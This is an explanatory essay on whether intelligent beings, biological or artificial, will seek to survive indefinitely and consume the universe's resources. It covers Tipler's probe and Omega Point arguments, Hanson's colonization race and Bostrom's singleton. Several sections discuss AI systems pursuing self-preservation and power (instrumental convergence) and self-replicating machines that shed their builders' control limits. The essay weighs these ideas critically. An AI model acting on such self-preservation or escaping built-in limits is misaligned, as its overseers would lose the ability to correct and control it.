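# Whether intelligence will seek to survive indefinitely and consume the resources of the universe

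## The question and the ideas it rests on

Several physicists and philosophers have argued that intelligent beings will try to survive for as long as they can, and that they will spread through space to get the matter and energy this requires. Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, made this argument in cosmology about biological species and their descendants. In work on artificial intelligence, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about machines that pursue a goal.

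Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, wrote that intelligent life in the long run ought to look like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain". He meant this fairly literally. Given time, life could take apart asteroids, then planets the size of Jupiter, then stars, and a galaxy with such life in it would start to disappear. Survival needs energy and energy comes from matter, so Tipler thought any fixed limit on how much matter life may convert would eventually lead to extinction.

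Intelligent beings would consume a galaxy only if several things were true. They would have to want to survive, and to keep wanting it after their own star and every later star had died. They would have to regard matter anywhere as something to use, and want more of it however much they had. They would also have to be able to cross the distances between stars and galaxies, turn what they found into something useful, and continue for billions of years without destroying themselves or losing interest. Tipler covers the desire to survive in half a sentence, calling it a "reasonable Darwinian assumption" that survival will be a central motivation of every intelligent species. Even if he is right, that leaves open how long a species would seek to survive and how much matter that would take.

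### Three claims about what intelligent beings want

It helps to pull apart three claims, each more ambitious than the one above it:

1. An intelligent being wants to survive for now.
2. It wants to survive without end.
3. It wants all the resources it can reach.

Wanting to survive for now does not imply wanting to survive forever. A ninety-year-old woman can, without contradicting herself, take her blood pressure tablets and look both ways before she crosses the road, yet sign a form asking doctors not to restart her heart.

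Wanting to last forever also does not imply wanting everything. A monastery may hope to last until the end of the world and have no plans to expand into the next valley. Tipler would answer that the monks will eventually run out of firewood and need the next valley. Perhaps they will, but that argument adds a contested premise about energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way of living forever on a finite stock of it.

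A being could also want all the resources within reach without wanting to outlast its task. An election campaign, for example, spends every dollar it can raise and shuts down the week after the vote.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument that AI systems will seek power and so endanger humanity for using evidence for a modest claim to support an ambitious one. The argument depends on a strong version of its main premise, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes a version that strong.

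Tipler's claim is about the survival of intelligence, not of individuals or even species, so it offers very little to someone who personally wants to live forever. He follows Darwin in expecting no species to reach the distant future unaltered, and he counts thinking machines among our possible descendants. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) raises the difficulty that a civilization's values might drift so far over billions of years that we would be tempted to say it had died and something else had taken its place.

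### Wanting and succeeding

Whether an agent wants something and whether it would get it are separate questions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, separates them in the argument for AI catastrophe. One premise is that artificial agents tend to seek power, and another includes the claim that a superhuman agent would probably succeed.

An intelligence could want to spread through the universe and survive forever even if it could do neither. To get beyond the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, a craft needs a starting speed of more than 1% of the speed of light, according to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022). That is a hundred times faster than the chemical rockets humanity has launched so far. Surviving forever may be impossible for any intelligence. On the standard picture of the far future, the universe runs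 down to a state of maximum entropy, and Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, points out that nobody could go on extracting work forever in such a universe.

Something can also succeed in spreading without wanting to, as mould does on a loaf of bread. So an untouched galaxy would not prove that nobody wanted its resources, nor would a consumed one prove that most intelligent beings are greedy.

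### Three grounds for the claims

Some writers argue from inheritance or selection. Living things descend from ancestors that survived long enough to breed, so evolution has given them a drive to survive, and an intelligent species would presumably keep it. The selection argument is that whatever survives and spreads will come to predominate, even if most of its neighbours prefer not to spread.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that surviving and gaining resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent could recognize this without an inherited fear of death.

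Tipler adds physical necessity, by far the oddest of the three grounds. He holds that the laws of physics would contradict one another unless life lasted to the end of time, which makes what anybody wants almost irrelevant.

### Goals, chances and time

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Someone who saves up for a piano wants the money to buy the piano, and the piano to make music, but she wants the music for its own sake.

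Survival can be a goal in itself or a means to another goal. A courier with no fear of death still has to stay alive until she delivers her parcel, but after that she no longer has this reason to survive. An instrumental wish to survive lasts as long as the goal it serves, so it becomes a wish to survive indefinitely only if that goal is never finished.

To predict what an agent will do, theorists need a rule for how it chooses, and the usual one is expected-utility maximization. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how well the outcome serves its final goals. For each option it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

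$$EU(\text{option}) = \sum_i p_i \, u(\text{outcome}_i)$$

Suppose an agent wants as many trees as possible. It can plant 100 trees for certain, or try a risky site with a 30% chance of 500 trees and a 70% chance of none. The safe site has an expected score of 100 and the risky one 150, so the agent chooses the risky site. If it instead cares only about having at least 50 trees, the safe site scores 1 and the risky one 0.3, so it chooses the safe site. The agent picks the option with the higher expected score in both cases, but with the first goal it always has a use for another tree, while with the second it has no use for a fifty-first except as a spare.

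Tarsney adopts the rule because it is standard in this field, but calls it a substantive assumption. Some have argued that any sufficiently optimized agent will behave like an expected-utility maximizer, because agents that choose differently expose themselves to sure losses, but Tarsney is sceptical.

Discounting means giving less weight to results the later they come. At a rate of $r$ per year, a result worth $V$ that arrives in $t$ years counts as $V/(1+r)^t$. At 3%, a benefit of 100 counts as about 5 if it comes in a century and as almost nothing if it comes in a million years. At the same rate, an endless life that yields one unit of value a year adds up to only about 34 units, and the first hundred years supply 95% of them.

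An agent that discounts like this wants to survive for now but would sacrifice almost nothing today to survive in the very distant future. If it is still around in a million years, though, it will want to survive the next century exactly as much as it now wants to survive this one. It could go on indefinitely by wanting only the near future at every step, and an observer would have trouble telling it from an agent that had wanted to live forever all along. The two would act differently if survival required a sacrifice very early, such as leaving a comfortable planet long before its star became dangerous. Discounting also matters for the mathematics because, as Tarsney notes, the existing theorems about power-seeking assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards.

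Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program with its scoring reversed will look for the quickest way to lose, with the same skill it used for winning. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a being intelligent enough to dismantle stars would also be wise enough to see no point in it. The thesis is also awkward for Tipler, because it means that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to survive, so there must be some other reason to expect one.

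*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right for animals, and it supports the claim that evolved beings want to survive for now. It gives little support to the other two claims. A rabbit, for example, needs only a limited amount of grass. The argument also needs a further step to cover artificial agents, because engineers build and train them, whereas rabbits evolved.

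### How much there is to reach

The universe is expanding. Space stretches between galaxies that gravity does not hold together, and the further apart two galaxies are, the faster they separate. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, although gravity should slow it, as Schilling (2026) recounts in *Dark energy could be fading*. "Dark energy" is the name for whatever causes the acceleration. If the acceleration continues, nothing leaving here today could ever reach some galaxies, even at the speed of light, because the gap ahead grows too fast. The reachable universe is everything nearer than those galaxies. Ord puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years, based on where the galaxies are now, and its contents at about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Davis places the edge at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures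 how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), which agrees with Ord. Tipler's figure was about 10 billion light years, so the current estimate gives his locusts about four and a half times the volume.

About three galaxies a year become unreachable, or one part in 5 billion of those within reach. A civilization that waited a million years before setting out would lose only about one part in 5,000, so speed matters far more than an early start. The distance a ship can cover is proportional to its speed, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilization that averages a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed. That is still roughly 20 million galaxies. Its ships would have to keep their engines running, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. According to the figures in *Seven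 Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity*, a star that leaves its galaxy at a tenth of light speed and then drifts covers about 850 million light years, around half the distance Ord's method gives for a ship that holds its speed.

An agent may be unable to use most of the matter it can reach, because dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, by Ord's estimate. Even at light speed, it takes up to 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. An agent that discounts the future by just one part in a billion per year gives results at that date about a ten-trillionth of their full weight. An agent would therefore want the whole reachable universe from the outset only if it hardly discounted at all. An agent that discounted more could get there only by repeatedly wanting the next galaxy along.

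All these numbers assume that dark energy keeps a constant density, as it does in ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. Recent data cast some doubt on that assumption. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping tens of millions of galaxies. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that when the DESI team combined its results with other data, it found evidence at the level of 3 to 4 sigma that dark energy varies over time. Chance alone would produce a 3-sigma signal about once in 370 tries and a 4-sigma signal about once in 16,000. Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret the result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced, and George Efstathiou of Cambridge, who is more confident that the team has misinterpreted its result than the team is that the result is not a fluke.

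A few astronomers go further and doubt that the expansion is currently accelerating. *Still non-accelerating* (2026) defends the view that the ages of the stars that exploded have biased the supernova measurements behind the 1998 discovery. Wiseman and colleagues (2026), in *Still Accelerating*, looked for the drift in brightness that this bias would cause and found a drift consistent with zero. They also conclude that the challengers overstated the age difference between near and distant supernovae by a factor of three to five. For now, the evidence still seems to favor acceleration.

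It is less clear whether the acceleration will last, and the answer affects how much a civilization could ever get. Ord calculates that if dark energy is only somewhat weaker than in the standard model, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If acceleration stops altogether, a traveller could keep reaching new galaxies without limit. The universe could also collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of fading dark energy to the data and found a 93.8% probability that expansion eventually reverses. That percentage depends on one model and one set of starting assumptions, so it is hardly a forecast. But Tipler's argument from physical necessity requires a collapse, and if one is coming, the 16.5 billion light year figure will have to be recalculated.

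## Tipler's argument from self-reproducing probes

Tipler (1981) argued that humanity is the only intelligent species in the galaxy. The paper, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, is a Catalan translation of his 1980 English paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". Tipler reasoned that any species able to send radio messages between the stars would soon be able to send machines too, and that those machines would have reached every star by now, including ours. We see none here, so he concluded that no other such species exists.

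The argument works only if intelligent beings would want to spread. A galaxy full of species that stay at home would also leave our solar system without visitors, so the lack of visitors can't show that intelligent beings want to spread. Tipler needs separate reasons for that claim, and he gives several.

### One probe for a whole galaxy

A self-reproducing probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them to other stars. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle build any device, including itself, if given the materials and a program. Tipler remarked that a human being is already such a machine, specialised for the surface of the Earth.

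Tipler's probe would carry a von Neumann machine of roughly human intelligence, a rocket to slow it down on arrival, and a solar sail or electric engine for moving around. At its first star, it would look for asteroids and comets to use as raw material. Some asteroids are mostly iron and nickel, and others are rich in hydrocarbons. The machine would build new probes, and rockets to launch them at the nearest stars, where each probe would do the same. The original machine could then survey the system and radio its findings home. It could also start a colony by assembling a fertilised egg from stored genetic information, growing it in an artificial womb and having robots raise the child.

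Tipler worked out how fast the wave of probes would advance. If stars are on average a distance $d$ apart, probes fly at speed $v$, and each needs a time $t$ to build its copies, the wave moves at

$$\frac{d}{d/v + t}$$

Tipler assumed that stars are 5 light years apart, that probes travel at 5% of the speed of light, and that building new probes takes 100 years. Each hop then takes 100 years of flight and 100 of construction, so the probes would spread 5 light years every 200 years and cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in 4 million years. With the chemical rockets of 1980, helped by close passes of Jupiter and the Sun, a probe could leave at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.03% of the speed of light. Each hop would then take nearly 17,000 years, and crossing the galaxy would take about 300 million years.

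In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler says that a probe with our rocket technology would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star and that probes would fill the galaxy within 100 million years. These figures are inconsistent, because a probe that slow would need almost a billion years to cross the galaxy. The astronomer Jason Wright calculated, according to the website Centauri Dreams, that probes about as fast as the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so the error does not defeat Tipler's argument.

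Travel limits the spread much more than copying does. If every probe built three others, 24 generations would produce more than enough probes for the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, but 24 hops of 5 light years would take them only 120 light years from home. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022) cites an estimate that probes could colonize the galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years, which would require hops of thousands of light years.

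Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost less than a billion dollars. He would send three in case some failed, so exploring the galaxy would cost about $3 billion, a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost. Fast probes would be far too expensive to launch from Earth, since a nuclear-powered one that could brake at its destination would cost about a hundred times the yearly output of the United States, nearly all of it for fuel. He therefore proposed that the slow probe carry plans for fast ones and build them at the first star, out of matter that nobody could use for anything else, although this plan would bring no news back for at least 10,000 years.

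### Why a species would send one

Tipler thought almost any motive would be enough for a species to launch a probe. A species that wanted to contact others would find a probe better than radio, because it would not have to guess which frequency they were listening on. The probe could build something impossible to overlook in orbit around their planet, such as a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across. A curious species would learn about other planetary systems even if it found nobody there. A species that feared or despised aliens would want to reach uninhabited stars before they did. If it was worried about its own survival, it would gain a refuge from nuclear war or the death of its star. Whatever the reason for the launch, the same probe could go on to explore the whole galaxy at no further expense.

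None of these motives involves wanting to live forever or to own everything, so in the 1980 argument intelligence reaches every star without anyone having either desire. A curious species, for example, needs only a few asteroids from each system and can leave the rest alone.

Tipler also argued from biology that all living things have a dispersal phase in which they tend to move into new environments, because natural selection acts on the tendency to disperse. Genes limit how far most species disperse, he wrote, while technology sets the limit for an intelligent species. He claimed only that some groups within a species would try to expand into the galaxy.

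His later paper has a simpler argument about survival, and a much bolder one:

1. The Sun will swell and vaporize the Earth within about 6 billion years, and something similar awaits every species that evolves on a watery planet.
2. Survival will be a central motivation of all intelligent species.
3. So all of them will eventually leave home and colonize their own star system.
4. After that, nothing can stop them spreading to other stars.

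Even if every species does leave, the fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. A species that only wanted to outlive its star could move once, to a small red star that will burn for trillions of years. When that star faded, it could move again. The species would have a reason to find another home, and perhaps to keep a few spares as insurance, but no reason to settle a hundred billion systems.

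The second step is the Darwinian premise, which is only about what intelligent beings want. Tipler writes that "there is no evidence from evolutionary biology that intelligence should survive indefinitely," since most species that ever lived have died out without descendants. This doesn't contradict the premise, because animals that went extinct, such as dodos, presumably tried to stay alive too.

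A stronger objection follows from a point Tipler makes elsewhere in the paper. He argues that evolution could not have been aiming at human beings, because natural selection operates only during an animal's lifetime and can't favour a gene for its use a billion years later. By the same reasoning, selection can't have given anyone a desire to outlast the Sun, since no ancestor left more offspring by having one. Selection favours survival only so far as it helps reproduction: a Pacific salmon spends its last strength on spawning and dies. So the Darwinian premise gives good support to the claim that evolved beings want to survive for now and want their young to survive. Anyone who wants more than that has probably reasoned their way to it, for example by caring about their grandchildren and noticing that the grandchildren will have grandchildren too.

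### Fast and slow reproducers

Stars are a little like islands in an ocean, and Tipler borrowed the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson's theory of how species colonize islands. Its two strategies are named after a population's growth rate, $r$, and the number its environment can support, $K$. An r-strategist reproduces as fast as it can at the expense of everything else, which works well on an empty island. Once the island is full, a K-strategist does better by breeding less and looking after its surroundings.

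Tipler expected the first probes to reach a system to follow the r-strategy. After living there for some time, colonists would switch to the K-strategy, conserving what they had and sending only a few probes to other stars. He thought Western society had been an r-strategist for several centuries and was starting to change as it reached the limits of its environment.

Tipler's 1980 argument is hard to reconcile with his later picture of life as a horde of locusts. In the 1980 version, the desire for new territory belongs to one stage of settlement and fades in places the frontier has passed. Tipler also suggested that species might agree to build colonies only around stars without inhabited planets.

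### The Limited Resources Argument

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler no longer allows for restraint, and he argues that intelligent life must be rare because it consumes so much. His Limited Resources Argument assumes that every intelligent species expands and never stops. A single species can't use up its surroundings faster than light can cross them, so our galaxy would last it at least 100,000 years and the Virgo cluster at least 60 million. Several species that start in different places would use up the same matter sooner, because each has less distance to cover. If a thousand species were evenly spaced, each would have a thousandth of the volume and a tenth of the distance, so they could use up everything in a tenth of the time. They would then all die, so the more common intelligent life is, the sooner it goes extinct.

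This alone doesn't show how common intelligence is, since it might be common but bound to die out. To conclude that intelligence is rare, Tipler has to add his claim that physics guarantees life will last to the end of time.

It is also strange behaviour for beings whose main motive is survival. If they could see the shortage coming, they would have good reason to ration. A finite stock runs out with or without a limit, and it lasts longer if everybody uses it slowly, so Tipler's point that any fixed limit ends in extinction doesn't rule out rationing. Refusing a limit makes sense only if those who go on consuming can eventually reach an unlimited supply, which he thinks a collapsing universe would provide. Competition is a better reason to expect no rationing, because a species that leaves a star alone may be leaving it for a greedier neighbour. The neighbours might then use up the galaxy's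 resources even though every one of them would have preferred to make them last.

### Growth, cost and patience

The astronomers who hoped to hear from aliens by radio had the most to lose from Tipler's argument. According to Centauri Dreams, Carl Sagan and William Newman called it solipsistic in 1983 because it made humanity a special case, contrary to what astronomers had learned since Copernicus. Their objection is a reason to doubt his conclusion, but it doesn't identify a faulty step in his argument.

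In 1981, Newman and Sagan modelled colonization as a slow diffusion, like one gas seeping into another. According to Drake (1985), they found that the frontier moves much more slowly than the ships do, and that filling the galaxy takes about as long as the galaxy has existed. They were willing to assume that populations don't grow at all, so a colony has little reason to found another one. In Tipler's formula, this means a much larger $t$. If each colony waited a million years before sending out the next, the wave would need 20 billion years to cross the galaxy, however fast the ships were.

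Sagan and Newman also gave a reason to expect such restraint, in a 1983 passage that Hanson (1998) quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. They argued that civilizations that settle disputes by violence don't last long once they have the weapons to destroy themselves, so those that survive have learned to live with others in mutual respect. They said this must apply, with very high precision, "to every state and every individual within the civilization". That is a demanding condition, because a civilization might well avoid nuclear war and still contain one group that wants to launch a probe. A civilization that has given up violence could also still expand, for example by settling an uninhabited asteroid belt.

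In March 1982, after publishing a short version of Tipler's paper, the magazine *Physics Today* printed several pages of letters in response. Preuss and Bolin, in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, were pleased that somebody had at last contradicted Sagan, but most of the other correspondents thought Tipler was wrong. The astronomer Frank Drake, after whom the standard equation for estimating the number of civilizations in the galaxy is named, objected mainly to the cost. He complained of "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He estimated that a probe with its mining equipment would weigh hundreds of tons and cost more than Apollo, and that accelerating it to a tenth of the speed of light would take as much energy as the United States produced in a century.

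Tipler (1982) replied in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, dividing the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. On cost, he pointed out that his plan used slow probes, which he now priced at $3 billion to $30 billion, up from less than $1 billion two years earlier. A fast probe would cost about $100 trillion, but the price of raw materials had been falling relative to wages for two centuries. If that continued for another 400 years, and a population spread across the solar system paid for the probe, he thought it would be no harder to fund than a project costing $1 billion to $100 billion in 1982, when the American defence budget was about $200 billion.

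Drake later argued that sending a kilogram to another star at a tenth of light speed takes about 7 million times as much energy as putting it into orbit near home, and about 100 million times as much after allowing for braking and other losses. Sunlight could support some $10^{22}$ people in our solar system. He concluded that a civilization short of room would build in its own planetary system, and that colonizing the stars is irrational.

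This seems right as an answer to overcrowding, and it would be right even if starships were cheap. At 1% growth a year, today's 8 billion people would become $10^{22}$ in about 2,800 years. Another 2,550 years at that rate would fill a hundred billion systems with that many people each, roughly the whole galaxy. Even light leaving today would have crossed only about a twentieth of the galaxy by then, so population growth has to end early whether or not anyone leaves. The comparison is weaker against Tipler's actual plan, because he would pay for three probes and let them build the rest.

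Tipler's argument still requires somebody willing to wait. The physicist Michael Gerver observed how hard it was to get human beings to spend $30 billion on research that would pay off in 10 or 20 years, and he could easily believe that fewer than one species in 10 billion would spend that much on research that would pay off in 10,000. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, saw no human precedent for planning research over periods so much longer than a lifetime. Somebody who discounts at only 1% a year would want about $10^{43}$ dollars back after 10,000 years for each dollar spent. The launch therefore requires either a very patient species or an immediate reward, such as pride in having done it.

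Other readers doubted that such probes would be built. The physicist Jonathan Katz wrote that no existing computer was at all intelligent or any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. His remark about intelligence has dated more than the one about reproduction, although *The prospect of von neumann probes* describes plans to make motors and vacuum tubes from asteroid material with 3D printers. Eric Jones and Barham Smith, of Los Alamos, agreed with Tipler that humanity may be the first technological species in the galaxy but thought the machines were silly. They couldn't see why any product of Darwinian evolution would leave the galaxy to robots when it could go itself, and in their simulations human migrants filled the galaxy in at most 100 million years.

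### Machines that get out of hand

Sagan's other objection was that self-reproducing machines would be too dangerous to build. They might go on copying themselves and convert everything they found into more machines. Benford argued that the machines would mutate as living things do, because no copying process is perfect and cosmic rays would alter their programs on the way. Some mutants might compete with their makers for raw materials or come back to attack them. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), partly to avoid using up matter that later generations would need.

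Tipler had considered the danger in 1980 and offered three answers. First, the designers could integrate the controlling instructions so closely with the rest of the program that a copy that lost them would not work at all. Second, the probes could found colonies of the original species, and the colonists could destroy any machine that went wrong. Third, the makers could stop worrying, because an intelligent machine would be a person made of metal. He argued that as civilizations outgrow racism, they should come to accept such machines as their heirs, with the same right to freedom. In his later paper, he adds that the same worry applies to our biological descendants.

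The third answer weakens the argument considerably. If the machines are free, what fills the galaxy depends on what they want, and the Darwinian premise about their makers is no longer enough to predict it.

Engineers have since worked on the first. *The prospect of von neumann probes* describes a proposal modelled on body cells, which can divide only a limited number of times. Each probe would carry a counter, and when it ran out, the probe's memory would degrade and it could make no more copies. The editorial says that this needs further layers of protection, and that cancer cells sometimes get round the biological limit. The basic difficulty is that a probe whose counter breaks will leave more descendants than one whose counter works, so copying favours the fault that the designers most want to prevent.

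### Hanson's selection argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built a theory of colonization on this kind of selection. He makes much weaker assumptions about motives than Tipler, who says that every intelligent species will want to expand. Hanson allows colonists to have many different motives and asks which colonists will be at the frontier after a very long time.

In the model that Hanson published in 1998, colonists send "seeds" to "oases", which are stars or other places with concentrated resources. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, and the colony launches more seeds. The first to arrive at an empty oasis keeps it. Suppose a colony launches $N$ seeds, and colonists must on average launch $A$ seeds for one to survive the trip. If $x$ is the distance between one colony and the next, and $T$ the time between them, the colonists at the very front are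 those who achieve

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{N}{A} \ge 1$$

The colonists at the front move as fast as anyone can without dying out. Suppose each colony there launches 1,000 seeds, of which 10 survive. One survivor is enough to replace a colony, so a colony could launch earlier with fewer seeds, or send them faster and lose more, and still keep up its numbers. It would pull ahead of the others, and its descendants would become the new front. This would repeat until no room for improvement was left.

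This could happen even if most people stayed at home and most colonists disliked the race. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that one or two colonists determined to win at any cost might be enough, given enough generations of competition. This answers much of the criticism of Tipler. Gerver may be right that hardly anybody would pay for a probe, and Sagan and Newman may be right that most long-lived civilizations are peaceful and don't grow. But as long as a few expanders get away and their descendants keep expanding, expanders will still occupy the frontier.

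Frontier colonists would use only what helps them grow quickly and then leave, without caring what happens to the place afterwards. Anyone who stopped to dismantle a giant planet would fall behind. Hanson compares the region behind the front to a forest after a wildfire, with the kindling burnt and most of the tree trunks still standing. Some colonists might stay behind, and they could keep their systems indefinitely, since he assumes that attackers would lose more than they gained. Their preferences would decide what happened to most of the matter, and the race does little to shape those preferences. So selection gives good support to the idea that somebody will spread quickly if anybody starts. It gives much less support to the idea that intelligent beings will want all the resources they can reach, and the winners of the race would care little about the long run.

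The argument also depends on strong assumptions: that technology has stopped improving and everybody has it, that colonists' descendants resemble them, and that the race runs for a great many generations. Crossing the galaxy in Tipler's hops of 5 light years would take 20,000 generations, which leaves plenty of time for selection. But *Space races* points out that a civilization that settles the universe in long jumps goes through only a few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson himself claimed only that there was at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

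### Could one authority hold everyone back?

The colonization race that Hanson describes requires rivals who act independently, and Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a world without them. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to control its territory and prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a set of values that everyone had come to share, or a moral code that spread because its followers favoured one another. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might then be stable forever. He lists preventing such a colonization race among its advantages.

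Tipler thought that the speed of light ruled out this kind of control across a galaxy. If a colony 50,000 light years away broke the rules, the government would hear about it 50,000 years later, and its response would take at least another 50,000 to arrive. Hanson similarly argues that the home system can send better-equipped ships to overtake deserters at the frontier while it is still growing and inventing, but once its progress slows, it can't catch anyone with a big enough lead. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also allows for this, since it excludes a world government with independent space colonies nearby.

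This is a good argument against ruling a galaxy by sending orders, but a singleton made of shared values doesn't have to send any. Hanson considers an extreme case in which every colonist leaves Earth with nearly the same personality and works to stop neighbours, descendants and even their own future selves from changing. If those colonists wanted expansion to be slow, it would be, and they could enforce this locally without waiting for instructions.

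Such an arrangement needs extremely accurate copying. If the home government fills the galaxy with 100 billion probes, and one copy in a million loses its restraint, 100,000 probes could start a race. Their neighbours might catch most of them, but one at the frontier would have a head start and empty space ahead.

Tipler's answer to the fear of runaway machines is awkward for his own position. He said that designers could make the controlling instructions inseparable from the rest of the program. If they can, a cautious civilization could build its limits on expansion into the first probe, and the speed of light would not stop it from enforcing them. If they can't, a cautious civilization has good reason never to launch the probe, as Sagan recommended. It would then have to stop anyone else at home from launching one, which is easier than policing a galaxy but would have to continue for as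 long as the civilization lasted.

A singleton might not want to keep anyone from expanding, either. It could decide to take every star within reach, and with no rivals to outrun, it could stop to use each one thoroughly.

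## Tipler's Omega Point argument that life must last to the end of time

Tipler's argument about probes depends on what intelligent species want. His Omega Point argument hardly seems to, because it holds that the laws of physics themselves require life to last. It grew out of the final anthropic principle, which he and the physicist John Barrow proposed in 1986. Anthropic principles connect the features of the universe with the existence of observers. The mildest is only that nobody will ever observe a universe in which observers can't live. The final anthropic principle is a prediction that the universe must at some stage produce intelligent information processing, which "once it comes into existence, will never die out". The science writer Martin Gardner mocked it by suggesting the name "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP.

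The principle is about information processing because Tipler thinks life is information processing. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), he counts anything that codes information which natural selection preserves as living. For life to last forever, some information processing must continue until the end of time, the total amount must be infinite, and the memory available for it must be able to grow without limit. A computer with finite memory that ran forever would eventually start repeating itself, and Tipler doesn't count having the same thoughts over and over as living forever.

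Tipler measures the length of a life by the number of thoughts in it, so a being that thinks ten times as much as another has lived ten times as long. By this measure, life could last forever even if time ended after a finite number of years, provided that the last second of the universe had room for infinitely many thoughts and someone was there to think them.

### How a hypothesis became a law

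In 1989, Tipler assumed that the universe can sustain life indefinitely and worked out what else would have to be true. He predicted, among other things, that the universe is closed, meaning that it has a finite volume but no edge, just as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no edge. In his abstract for *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*, he reports that life could not last forever in any of the standard models of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion just after the Big Bang, but might in a closed universe.

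Tipler opened his 1994 book, *The Physics of Immortality*, by promising readers that physics would bring back the dead. But in *Tipler*, a long Internet Infidels review of the book, the philosopher Graham Oppy quotes a later chapter in which Tipler wrote: "I do not even believe in the Omega Point." Tipler thought his theory had a very good chance of being right, but said its only support so far was its beauty. Oppy remarks in *Colonising the Galaxies* that this beauty seems to lie mainly in promising people what they want.

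Within a decade, Tipler had turned this assumption into a conclusion. "I do not assume life survives to the end of time," he writes in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, because he now thinks its survival follows from known physics. *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) adds that the laws of physics also require life to "improve to infinity."

### The argument in six steps

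The later version appears in its most compressed form in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, where most of it takes up a single paragraph. Unpacked, it goes like this:

1. Physics never destroys information. The complete state of the universe at one moment fixes its complete state at every other moment, earlier as well as later. Physicists call this unitarity. If you burn a letter, the ash, smoke and light together still contain, in principle, everything you would need to reconstruct the text.
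2. Black holes would destroy information if they had time to evaporate. Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole slowly radiates away its mass, and the radiation seemed to carry no record of what had fallen in. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about $10^{64}$ years to vanish. The universe must therefore stop expanding and collapse before then.
3. The collapsing universe can't have event horizons. An event horizon is a boundary that hides events from an observer permanently, however long she waits for a signal. Where horizons exist, Tipler argues, the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area, so the limit falls to zero as the universe shrinks to nothing. But the second law of thermodynamics says that entropy, a measure of the information in the microscopic arrangement of things, never decreases. The two rules conflict unless there are no horizons.
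4. A universe without event horizons is closed and ends in a single point. All its parts can keep signalling to one another until the last moment, and in the mathematics of spacetime, histories that never lose contact end at the same point. Tipler calls it the Omega Point, a name he took from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.
5. Without guidance, this ending is infinitely improbable. Among all the ways a closed universe could end, it is like one exact point on a dartboard. The collapse is also chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones. Tipler cites work by the mathematician James Yorke to argue that a chaotic system is likely to reach such a rare state only if something intelligent adjusts its controls.
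6. So life must be there, adjusting the collapse, right up to the end. Removing the horizons takes an infinite number of adjustments, so life has to process an infinite amount of information to make them.

The limit on information is a version of the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. In its general form, a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

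bits, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. Tipler, in *Genesis*, works out that anything of human size and weight can hold no more than about $2.6 \times 10^{45}$ bits. A hydrogen atom could hold up to about 4 million.

The steering needs energy, which Tipler proposes would come from the collapse. Gravitational energy is negative, and in a closed universe it exactly cancels the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy can grow without limit while the total stays at zero. Life could use this energy because the collapse would be uneven. A closed universe spends most of its collapse shrinking in two directions while stretching in the third. This makes radiation hotter in some directions than in others, and an engine can run on a difference in temperature.

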